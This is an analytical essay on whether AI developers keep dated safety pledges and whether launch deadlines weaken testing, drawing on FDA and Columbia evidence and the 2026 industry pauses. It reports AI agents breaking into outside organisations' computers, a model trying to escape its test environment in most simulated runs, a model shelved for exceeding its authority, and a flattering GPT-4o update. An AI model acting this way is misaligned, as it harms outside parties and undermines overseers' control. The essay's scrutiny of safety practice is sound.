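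On 19 October, 18 days after the due date, Anthropic retired the goal. It had kept the Constitution current and included interpretability evidence in all its recent reports on new models. It had red-teamed its safety arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had run the check on training data, found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely. When it later repeated the check on another sample, it also found nothing.

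Stopping a useless check is reasonable, but this one looked only for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude itself could detect. If Claude and the existing reviews have the same blind spots, they will miss the same problems, and Claude's check will look redundant.

The shortfall Anthropic admitted in red-teaming is more surprising. In February the company had high confidence in the parts of the goal that didn't depend on interpretability, including red-teaming, and only moderate confidence in the parts that did. Even so, it warned at the time that it would need to do more red-teaming to call it thorough.

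Anthropic could probably have called this goal "broadly achieved" with as much justification as it had for the security study. It published the shortfall instead, which makes its other grades somewhat more believable. But retiring the goal left alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, as the only one of the Roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal of its own. The only specific promise that remained was to update the Constitution. Anthropic still said that AI might fully automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and that it expected to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by then.

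### What falls due around the new year

Five goals were still open at the end of November, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay outlines possible legislation on several subjects, including embedded evaluators and the pace of AI development, the subjects of the two policy goals due on 15 December and 15 January.

Anthropic could try to count the essay towards both. It has already counted one document published before the deadline, which is fine if the document meets the goal. The December goal is specific enough to check, because the proposal has to explain how governments can support evaluators who work inside a company, including who funds them, what access they need and how they stay independent. Anthropic has some experience with this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR began work under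 such an arrangement in October.

The January policy goal is much harder to fail, because Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. The data-retention goal allowed the same choice, and the company published an explanation.

The two technical goals due on 1 January have vaguer completion criteria. For "eyes on everything", Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Version 3.0 of its policy referred to achieving this state, but the Roadmap's goal is only "moving toward" it, which almost any progress would satisfy. A useful grade would include the share of critical work that the records cover and the systems they leave out.

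Amodei's essay also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the decision did not follow any security incident. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Unlike every goal in the table, this plan sets no deadline for the safety work and makes training wait for it, though Anthropic itself decides when the progress is sufficient.

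### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made a far larger dated promise in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the same four years.

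The goal was a research ambition, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might not succeed. OpenAI controlled the computing power, so that part of the commitment should have been easy to verify. But the announcement included no schedule for providing it. OpenAI could claim to be on track whether the team got a steady supply from the start or most of it in the fourth year.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%.

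Neither account is ideal, because Leike was leaving OpenAI after a disagreement and Fortune's sources were anonymous. But the two accounts agree, and OpenAI could answer them by publishing the figures.

That summer a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the whole company, not for a single team. The original announcement was about aligning superintelligence, a much narrower subject. Under the broader reading, the 20% might include computing power for ordinary safety testing and content filters, much of which OpenAI would have needed anyway to sell its products.

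The four-year deadline falls in July 2027, but the team responsible for meeting it no longer exists. Anthropic's retirement of its Constitution goal was minor by comparison, and the company listed what it had and hadn't done.

### xAI's three months

xAI's promise was modest. When it published its draft safety framework for the Seoul deadline in February 2025, it said it would release an updated version within three months, which meant by about 10 May. The date passed with no new version and no public explanation. The Midas Project drew attention to the lapse.

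xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July, still without the finished framework, and finally published one on 20 August. Three months had become a little over six. Nobody had imposed the date on the company, and the task was to revise a document that already existed, so this should have been among the easiest safety promises to keep. xAI may have had good reasons for taking longer, such as wanting to improve the draft, but it didn't give any at the time. The missed date evidently didn't delay the launch.

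Other dated promises went better, at least formally. Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it aimed to have its framework fully implemented by early 2025. In February 2025 it reported using the framework in its process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of what "fully implemented" means. On 2 September 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI promised to release parental controls for ChatGPT within a month. It released them on 29 September. Any parent with an account could confirm that the controls existed, but it is harder to find out how well they protect a child.

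### Sorting the outcomes

| Outcome | Anthropic's goals | Other companies' promises |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Choice of security projects, data-retention report, policy proposals, output-tracing prototype, red-teaming | Google DeepMind's framework (by its own account), OpenAI's parental controls |
| Met with narrower scope | Security study | None |
| Moved | Security study, before its narrower finish | None |
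| Retired | Claude's Constitution | OpenAI's Superalignment plan |
| Missed in silence | None | xAI's framework, which came out late |

By this count, Anthropic met five of the seven goals it has closed. A stricter grader could reasonably count only two as met. The data-retention report didn't lead to the new goals that the summary had promised, the policy proposals focused on one country, and the red-teaming comparison left out chemical weapons. A percentage would therefore mostly reflect how strict the grader was.

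Anthropic had also picked goals that its staff thought achievable, and three of the five goals it met required only choosing projects, finishing a report or publishing proposals. None of the seven goals required the company to hold back a model. A good record on these goals is some evidence that Anthropic follows through on planned work, but not that it would keep a promise that required a sacrifice.

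Even a rough count for the other companies would be misleading. No one keeps a complete list of their dated promises, and people are more likely to remember a broken pledge about superintelligence than a minor security upgrade that arrived on time. A small promise that a company quietly dropped might also have gone unnoticed.

### Explanations before and after the date

Anthropic explained the delay to its security study ten days before the study was due. The notice gave outsiders a chance to object, and the company had to name a new date before it knew how the work would turn out. The notice isn't proof of good planning, because Anthropic presumably knew by then that it would miss the original date.

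When Anthropic gave its explanations on 19 October, it already knew that it had neglected physical security and done less red-teaming than it intended, so it could choose its description of success to fit those results. I see no sign of concealment in the delay itself, since five of the log's twelve entries carry that date and the company was probably updating everything at once. Still, anyone who checked the Constitution goal on 2 October would have found a deadline that had just passed and no explanation of what had happened.

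Developers could remove most of this problem by publishing a grade, even a provisional one, on the due date. Anthropic could add to each goal a short list of the parts that have to be finished and mark each one as done or not done. It already had such a list for the Constitution, and it explained that shortfall most clearly. In May 2025, xAI could have published one sentence giving a new date for its framework and a reason for the delay.

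## Whether a fixed date lowers the standard of readiness

Missing a safety milestone embarrasses a developer, but launching a product late can also lose it customers. If the launch date holds and testing time is cut, people in a hurry may accept evidence they would otherwise have sent back for more work. Nobody can measure this effect well for AI, because developers have launched few models and disclose little about how they tested them. The best statistics come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has approved more than a thousand new drugs, many under deadlines.

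### The drug-review clock

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year gave it money from drug companies to hire more staff, and in return set deadlines to speed up reviews. The FDA had six months to review "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest, cut to ten after 1997. It had to meet the deadline for nine drugs out of ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a review was late, finishing it could no longer help the FDA meet that target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry.

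Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied the effects of the FDA's drug review deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008. They found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems once they were on sale. FDA officials disputed the findings. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues re-examined the question with data covering a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012).

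They first estimated, for each month of a review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it hadn't yet approved, relative to a baseline. The baseline differs between priority and standard drugs, so the figures below are best compared within each row.

| Type of drug and deadline | Approval rate in the deadline month | Approval rate two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6 months | 17.5 | 1.5 |
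| Standard, 12 months | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 10 months | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Before 1992 there was no such peak. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved too, and the rate in the tenth month rose from 0.4 to 7.8. This is strong evidence that reviewers were responding to the deadline, though the fall after the ten-month deadline could be due to chance.

Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. They compared drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before it with drugs approved at other times, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. For the deadline drugs, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Safety alerts were also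 more common. Companies discontinued more dosage forms of the deadline drugs too, but that difference could be due to chance.

If, for example, 2% of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.92 would imply that about 12% of the deadline drugs were too. But withdrawals are rare, and the standard error implies that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to about 32. The study gives much better evidence that deadline drugs were withdrawn more often than that their odds of withdrawal were seven times as high.

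Carpenter and colleagues favour the explanation that the FDA rushed the end of the review, though they didn't test it directly. That is when staff settle a drug's label, including its warnings and which patients shouldn't take it. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications, and inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. If this explanation is right, many of the deadline drugs may have deserved approval, but with better warnings.

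The FDA's incentives resembled those in the deadline model described earlier. A missed deadline was immediately visible to everyone and carried a financial penalty, but a poor decision might damage the agency's reputation years later, if anyone noticed it.

### Disputes over the drug findings

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 study omitted obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear errors in its data. When they cleaned the data and added the missing variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli, who had also signed the FDA's letter against the 2008 study, were defending their agency's record, and Carpenter was defending a finding he had already published. The data included so few withdrawals that reclassifying a handful of drugs could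 change the result.

A separate team later found a smaller difference. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as the others (range of uncertainty 1.19 to 3.05). Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were new warnings and safety announcements, according to *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017). The result therefore supports Carpenter's finding on warnings much more than his finding on withdrawals. Carpenter's study also included some of the same drugs, so this isn't a completely independent test.

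Downing and colleagues also found that treatments reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as those reviewed more slowly. The easy cases probably went through quickly, while difficult drugs took longer and were more likely to be decided close to the deadline, so this finding doesn't show that faster review is safer. The main weakness of all these comparisons is that a drug with ambiguous evidence may both take until the last moment to approve and have safety problems later, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for novelty and priority, but they couldn't observe everything that makes a drug hard to judge.

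Deadlines probably did some harm at the margin, mostly through missing warnings. The studies don't show that the FDA would have done better without deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues accept that patients may have gained more from faster access than they lost from rushed approvals.

### A launch date at NASA

The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia had the records to show how people making rushed decisions came to think they were ready, whereas statistics can show only that such decisions turn out worse. Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, according to the executive summary of their report.

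The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had been working towards a fixed date, 19 February 2004, when a shuttle was due to carry up Node 2, the module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation, so meeting the date became a test of its management. Meeting it required ten shuttle flights in sixteen months, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the launch.

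The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote of "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement" to deliver the module by the set date. It also wrote that doubts about the date "were brushed aside" by NASA's leaders, in a passage reproduced by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet that here only quotes the report.

The effect on safety is clearest in how NASA handled an earlier foam strike, in October 2002, when foam came off a shuttle's tank and hit a booster. Managers let the next shuttle fly without an explanation, and the deadline for producing one slipped until after Columbia's launch. Treating the problem as serious could have grounded the fleet and made the Node 2 date impossible to meet. The board thought the date may well have influenced how managers handled both that strike and Columbia's, but it didn't claim that the date caused the accident.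 NASA had also grown used to losing foam over many years, including years with no such deadline.

*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the accident investigation, as saying that every manager reported no schedule pressure, while lower-level workers all reported a lot. This can happen in other organizations too. People who set a date may sincerely believe that anyone with a real concern would speak up, while the people with concerns assume that the date has already been decided. An outsider who interviewed only NASA's managers would have concluded that schedule pressure wasn't a problem.

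The board called deadlines an important management tool and did not recommend abolishing them. It asked NASA to keep checking whether meeting them added risk, and whether that risk was acceptable. One disaster can't show how often schedule pressure causes harm, because rushed flights that land safely don't get inquiries of this size.

### GPT-4o and shorter testing times

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The staff had squeezed the tests into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three sources said "we basically failed at the process".

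OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete them, but agreed that the timing was tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. Both sides therefore agree that the schedule was compressed, but disagree about whether this made the tests worse.

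The Wall Street Journal added a more serious claim that September. Its sources said that the safety staff had relied on incomplete data, and that an analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment, from August 2024, rated the model's persuasive ability as "medium", which its rules allowed. If the Journal's sources are right, the later analysis contradicted that rating, as one would expect if the assessment was rushed. But OpenAI hasn't published the analysis, and nobody has traced any harm to the model's persuasive ability.

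In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with the forthcoming o3. METR, which tested o3 before its release, wrote that it too had done its evaluation in a relatively short time. The Financial Times' sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released.

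OpenAI said that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones. This is partly reasonable, since a computer can ask a model ten thousand prepared questions overnight, and a company can reuse a testing system without spending months rebuilding it. But automation helps much less with dangers that nobody has thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. A tester with one week wouldn't have found them, even with automated tests.

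A short test is only weak evidence of a low standard. It would help to know what the testers planned to do, what they left out, and whether anyone who could delay the launch knew about the gaps.

Bad launches can also happen without a deadline. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but it released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. Nobody has suggested that a deadline was to blame. More time wouldn't have helped much, because the testers had already noticed the problem and the company gave more weight to the update's popularity.

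In the closest parallel from 2026, OpenAI allowed broad internal use before outside testers had finished. Delaying a launch can't protect against that, because internal use often begins well before the launch.

### An automated research intern, on schedule

In October 2025, OpenAI set a date for a capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream that the company thought it "plausible" to have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported this as an aim to build an "automated AI research intern". In a post the same day, Altman described an internal goal of an intern running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but said the company might totally fail to achieve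 it.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The October statements named a job and a date but no test, so it would be too strong to say that OpenAI changed the definition. People supplied their own definitions. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, told readers that the plan meant an AI that could handle entire research projects by itself. A reader who expected this of the intern would think that OpenAI had lowered the standard, but the company could reply that real interns mostly do well-defined tasks under supervision. The new definition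 also omits the chips that Altman mentioned.

The announcement includes evidence that agents became more useful. From January to July, their success rate generally rose at several levels of difficulty. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI says that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex work.

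The definition allows these interventions, since "under human direction" leaves room for help, and an intern who asks one good question during a day's work is still useful. But a system that needs a correction every hour also works under human direction, and OpenAI didn't say how much help would be too much, so it's hard to know what the definition rules out. Performance on tasks of four to eight hours is also weak evidence of performance on tasks that take several days.

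The success rates also have problems. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents do worse on research with no clear right answer, the published rates will be too high. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rates can rise because they get better at choosing. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and concedes that some are hard to interpret.

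Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) made the basic complaint that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI could have run a more convincing test by giving the same projects to interns and agents and asking researchers to judge the results without knowing who had done them.

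Declaring this target met too early wouldn't hurt anyone directly, but the case shows how a vague goal can help a company finish on time. The target is also close to a safety threshold. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for stronger protections once a model was as useful as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI gains publicity by announcing an intern, while announcing that a model had reached the engineer threshold would bring the burden of those protections. The same evidence about agents bears on both judgements, so outsiders should want OpenAI to apply the same standard of proof to each.

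### Releases that waited

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is the best recent counter-example to the idea that developers always put the launch date first, because the tests came late, when the product was nearly due, and OpenAI still stopped the release over the results.

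Circumstances made this decision easier. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another incident in September had led the company to stop much of its work on its most capable models. Releasing a new model that exceeded its authority would have been a commercial and political disaster. OpenAI had also begun selling GPT-6 Astra only that month, so its customers already had a new model. The case shows that a company can set aside a date because of a bad test result when it has just seen the danger first-hand, but it is weaker evidence of what a company would do after a year without incidents.

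Meta offers a second, less detailed example. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. An example of a company delaying its own model when necessary helps that argument, but he may still have been right about the reason for the delay.

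Two older delays are easier to follow, because OpenAI had announced the dates beforehand. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it demonstrated a new voice mode that it planned to give some paying users in late June. It then postponed that release by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, and partly to prepare its computers for the demand. So the launch that people cite as the standard case of rushed testing also included a delay made partly for safety. OpenAI kept the date for the main product and delayed only one feature, which is much less disruptive than postponing everything.

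The other delay was to a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, which OpenAI had planned to release in mid-July 2025. A few days before the planned release, Altman said that the company needed more time for safety tests and didn't know how long they would take. He added that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once it had released them. The model came out on 5 August, along with a study in which OpenAI had trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The study makes the stated reason for the delay more believable, because outsiders could see at least some of the work. But a strong rival model, Kimi K2, came out on the same day as Altman's announcement, and OpenAI would also have had a reason to wait if it was disappointed by how its own model compared.

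Altman's point about the weights probably matters more than the date itself. If a company can fix or withdraw a model after launch, it can tell itself that launching slightly too early is a small risk. It can't tell itself that about open weights, because it can't withdraw them once they are released. Companies are therefore probably more willing to move dates for releases they can't undo. This case fits that expectation, but it is only one case.

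### Why nobody can count the cases

Comparing the numbers of known rushed launches and delays would reveal very little about whether a fixed date lowers the standard of readiness, because both kinds of case usually don't become public.

The public normally learns that a launch was rushed only if an employee talks to a journalist. Employees have good reasons not to, including their careers, their shares in the company and confidentiality agreements. Often there is also nothing dramatic to report, because the model passes its shortened tests and no disaster follows its release. The staff who wanted another month can't show what they would have found. Journalists also tend to hear from people who are angry, so the cases that do come out may be worse than average.

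Most launch dates are internal, so a company that moves one from March to May does not need to tell anybody. Explaining the delay could worry investors and reveal to rivals that a new model exists and has a particular weakness. A good safety team may get a launch postponed so early that nobody outside the company hears of the delay. This would make the most careful developers look as if they never delayed anything.

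Companies may also overstate the role of safety in the delays they announce. A model can be late because it is unsafe, because it performs worse than hoped or because there aren't enough chips to run it. Often several of these reasons apply at once, and safety is the most flattering one to mention. An announcement is more convincing if the company names the test the model failed, as the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra did in outline, or later publishes what it did with the extra time.

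### How far the drug evidence carries over

Congress set the FDA's deadlines by law and tied money to them, while AI developers mostly choose their own launch dates and can change them. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, give a reason to think the drug studies may still apply to AI developers. They looked for rushed approvals before dates that no law had set.

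Cohen and colleagues found that 18.6% of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before holidays. In America they rose before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while the Asian countries showed the reverse. Official review targets can't explain this pattern, because they run from the day a company applies and so fall throughout the year. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators were trying to finish pending work before the month or year ended or a holiday began.

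Drugs approved before these informal dates went on to have more reported side effects, including more deaths and hospital stays. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that regulators had been saving more novel or harder-to-review drugs for December, or that companies had been timing their applications to get an easy December review. The December surge in approvals was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs before then, and drugs approved in those busy Decembers did even worse.

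Reports of side effects are a rough measure, since doctors report more problems with drugs that more people take. Cohen and colleagues also can't say whether patients were worse off overall, because a normally overcautious regulator might do some good by hurrying. But the regulators in the study could have waited until January, which makes it harder to argue that a self-imposed date is harmless because the people who set it can always change it.

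A launch date probably puts more pressure on an AI developer than the end of the year puts on a drug regulator. The developer profits from the launch and judges its own product, whereas the FDA reviews drugs that other companies make and sell. In these respects, the evidence from drug approvals may understate the problem for AI.

In other respects, the comparison with drug approvals may overstate the problem. A developer can watch how people use its model and change it within hours, while it may take years to add a missing warning to a drug's label. A developer also suffers directly if its product fails in an obvious way, which should make it careful about failures that customers notice, such as a chatbot that insults them. That incentive gives much less protection against a model that helps one person in ten million build a weapon, or one that behaves well until somebody gives it more authority.

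The larger difference is that AI developers publish no records comparable to those that let researchers study the FDA. The FDA recorded when each review began and ended, and doctors, companies and patients kept reporting harm for years after approval. Downing and colleagues followed the drugs they studied for a median of almost twelve years, and most AI models are obsolete long before then. If rushed testing made AI models twice as likely to have a serious hidden flaw, nobody outside the companies could currently detect the increase.

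Developers could make a similar study possible, without revealing much about their models, by publishing the original planned date for each launch, the date the final version was ready, and the dates each major safety test began and ended. Cohen and colleagues also suggest a "holding tank" for drugs, in which regulators would review again some of those approved during the busiest periods before giving the final go-ahead. A developer could do the same with any model whose tests finished in the last few days before launch, and ask people who had no part in the launch to do the second review.

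## How rival developers responded to the pauses and pledges of 2026

After its pause commitment ended, Anthropic still feared that stopping alone would only help less careful rivals. In June 2026 it warned in *When AI builds itself* that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got into outside organisations' computers during security tests, and both paused some of their work. Their rivals' responses are the best evidence so far on whether one developer's pause affects the others.

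### A letter about slowing down together

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually collected 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development across the industry. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, wrote that each company faced intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They didn't ask their employers to stop anything, though John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like the companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

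Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by defecting, though all would do better by cooperating. OpenAI's official response to the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". By then OpenAI had stopped some of its training, and Altman said the July incident had forced it to. The company seems to have regarded this pause as repair work, separate from the kind of slowdown the employees had in mind.

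### What stopped and what carried on

Much of what the two companies paused was reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and receives rewards for success.

| Pause | What stopped | What carried on | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about two weeks from 20 July | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Some other training, under tighter security | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
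| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and RL in higher-risk environments | Other RL training | New real-time monitoring and rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI, 11 days to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Apparently, work on less capable models | Repairs, and a ban on internet access |

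All four pauses were partial, and at OpenAI one set of restrictions mostly shifted work to other models. In early August, tests suggested that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59%, while the number allocated to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the fall. If those two groups include all the chips OpenAI counted, its total use fell by no more than about 11%. Most of OpenAI's researchers evidently kept working, though the restrictions may still have been worthwhile because Astra was the model that worried people.

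The lasting costs may matter more to competition than the two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 18 August, reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it watches. A rival that doesn't monitor its models this closely avoids that ongoing expense.

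*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentary, describes Anthropic's pause of RL training as similar to OpenAI's but smaller. Anthropic had already interrupted its work on a larger scale in the spring, before either company disclosed an incident. According to its 31 August account, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL training environments for about a month in April because it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work.

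This slowdown was more deliberate than anything that followed. But Anthropic described it in detail only months later, when it was too late for rivals to slow down at the same time.

### Conditions that the companies wrote as they went

Altman mentioned a training pause in July, but outsiders learned that it had lasted two weeks only from OpenAI's August announcement, after it was over. OpenAI defined its new security requirements in the weeks after the incident, so nobody could have known beforehand what would end the pause.

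OpenAI announced that its largest training run was still on hold. It said it would first use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough. It started the largest run ten days after the announcement.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports simulated tests based on the July incident. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself and published the result after restarting the run. The run was also for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

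One of OpenAI's restrictions followed a condition it had published earlier. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had crossed the "critical" hacking threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then required its strictest security for work on Astra, and much of that work stayed paused until staff could move it to safer systems. This is close to how an if-then commitment should work, because OpenAI acted before it had proof of danger, though it still decided for itself when the protections were good enough.

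OpenAI also adopted a much narrower stopping rule. If its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is easier to follow than a promise to stop all dangerous work because it has a specific trigger and time limit and usually interrupts only one task.

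During the pause, Anthropic also set conditions for restarting work. By the time it reported on 31 August, most of its RL training had resumed. Some high-risk environments would stay paused until staff reviewed them, and others until an improved monitor was ready. These conditions were specific, but only Anthropic could check whether it had met them.

As far as was publicly known, no outsider could confirm that either company had stopped what it said it had stopped. Journalists also had trouble following events. In mid-September, The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, although it had restarted about two weeks earlier. A rival that wanted to slow down for only as long as OpenAI did would have had trouble knowing when to resume.

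### Support within nine hours

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas that summer's pauses had lasted weeks.

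Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and didn't promise to slow down by itself. Amodei also insisted that no slowdown should allow China to overtake the United States and its allies, which in effect would let those countries abandon a slowdown if they risked losing their lead.

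Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that all four of the biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. The next day he added that companies didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption to start reassuring the public. Amodei had argued that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

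Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He linked it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body and said the details still needed work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors and wanted mechanisms "to make this more than just talk", but also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster.

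Elon Musk responded, "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. This is a large qualification, because the employees' letter was about AI research speeding up inside the companies, and holding back a finished model would not slow that research. Musk also has a commercial interest in good relations with Anthropic, which rents data-centre capacity from him, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

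Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic, and implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

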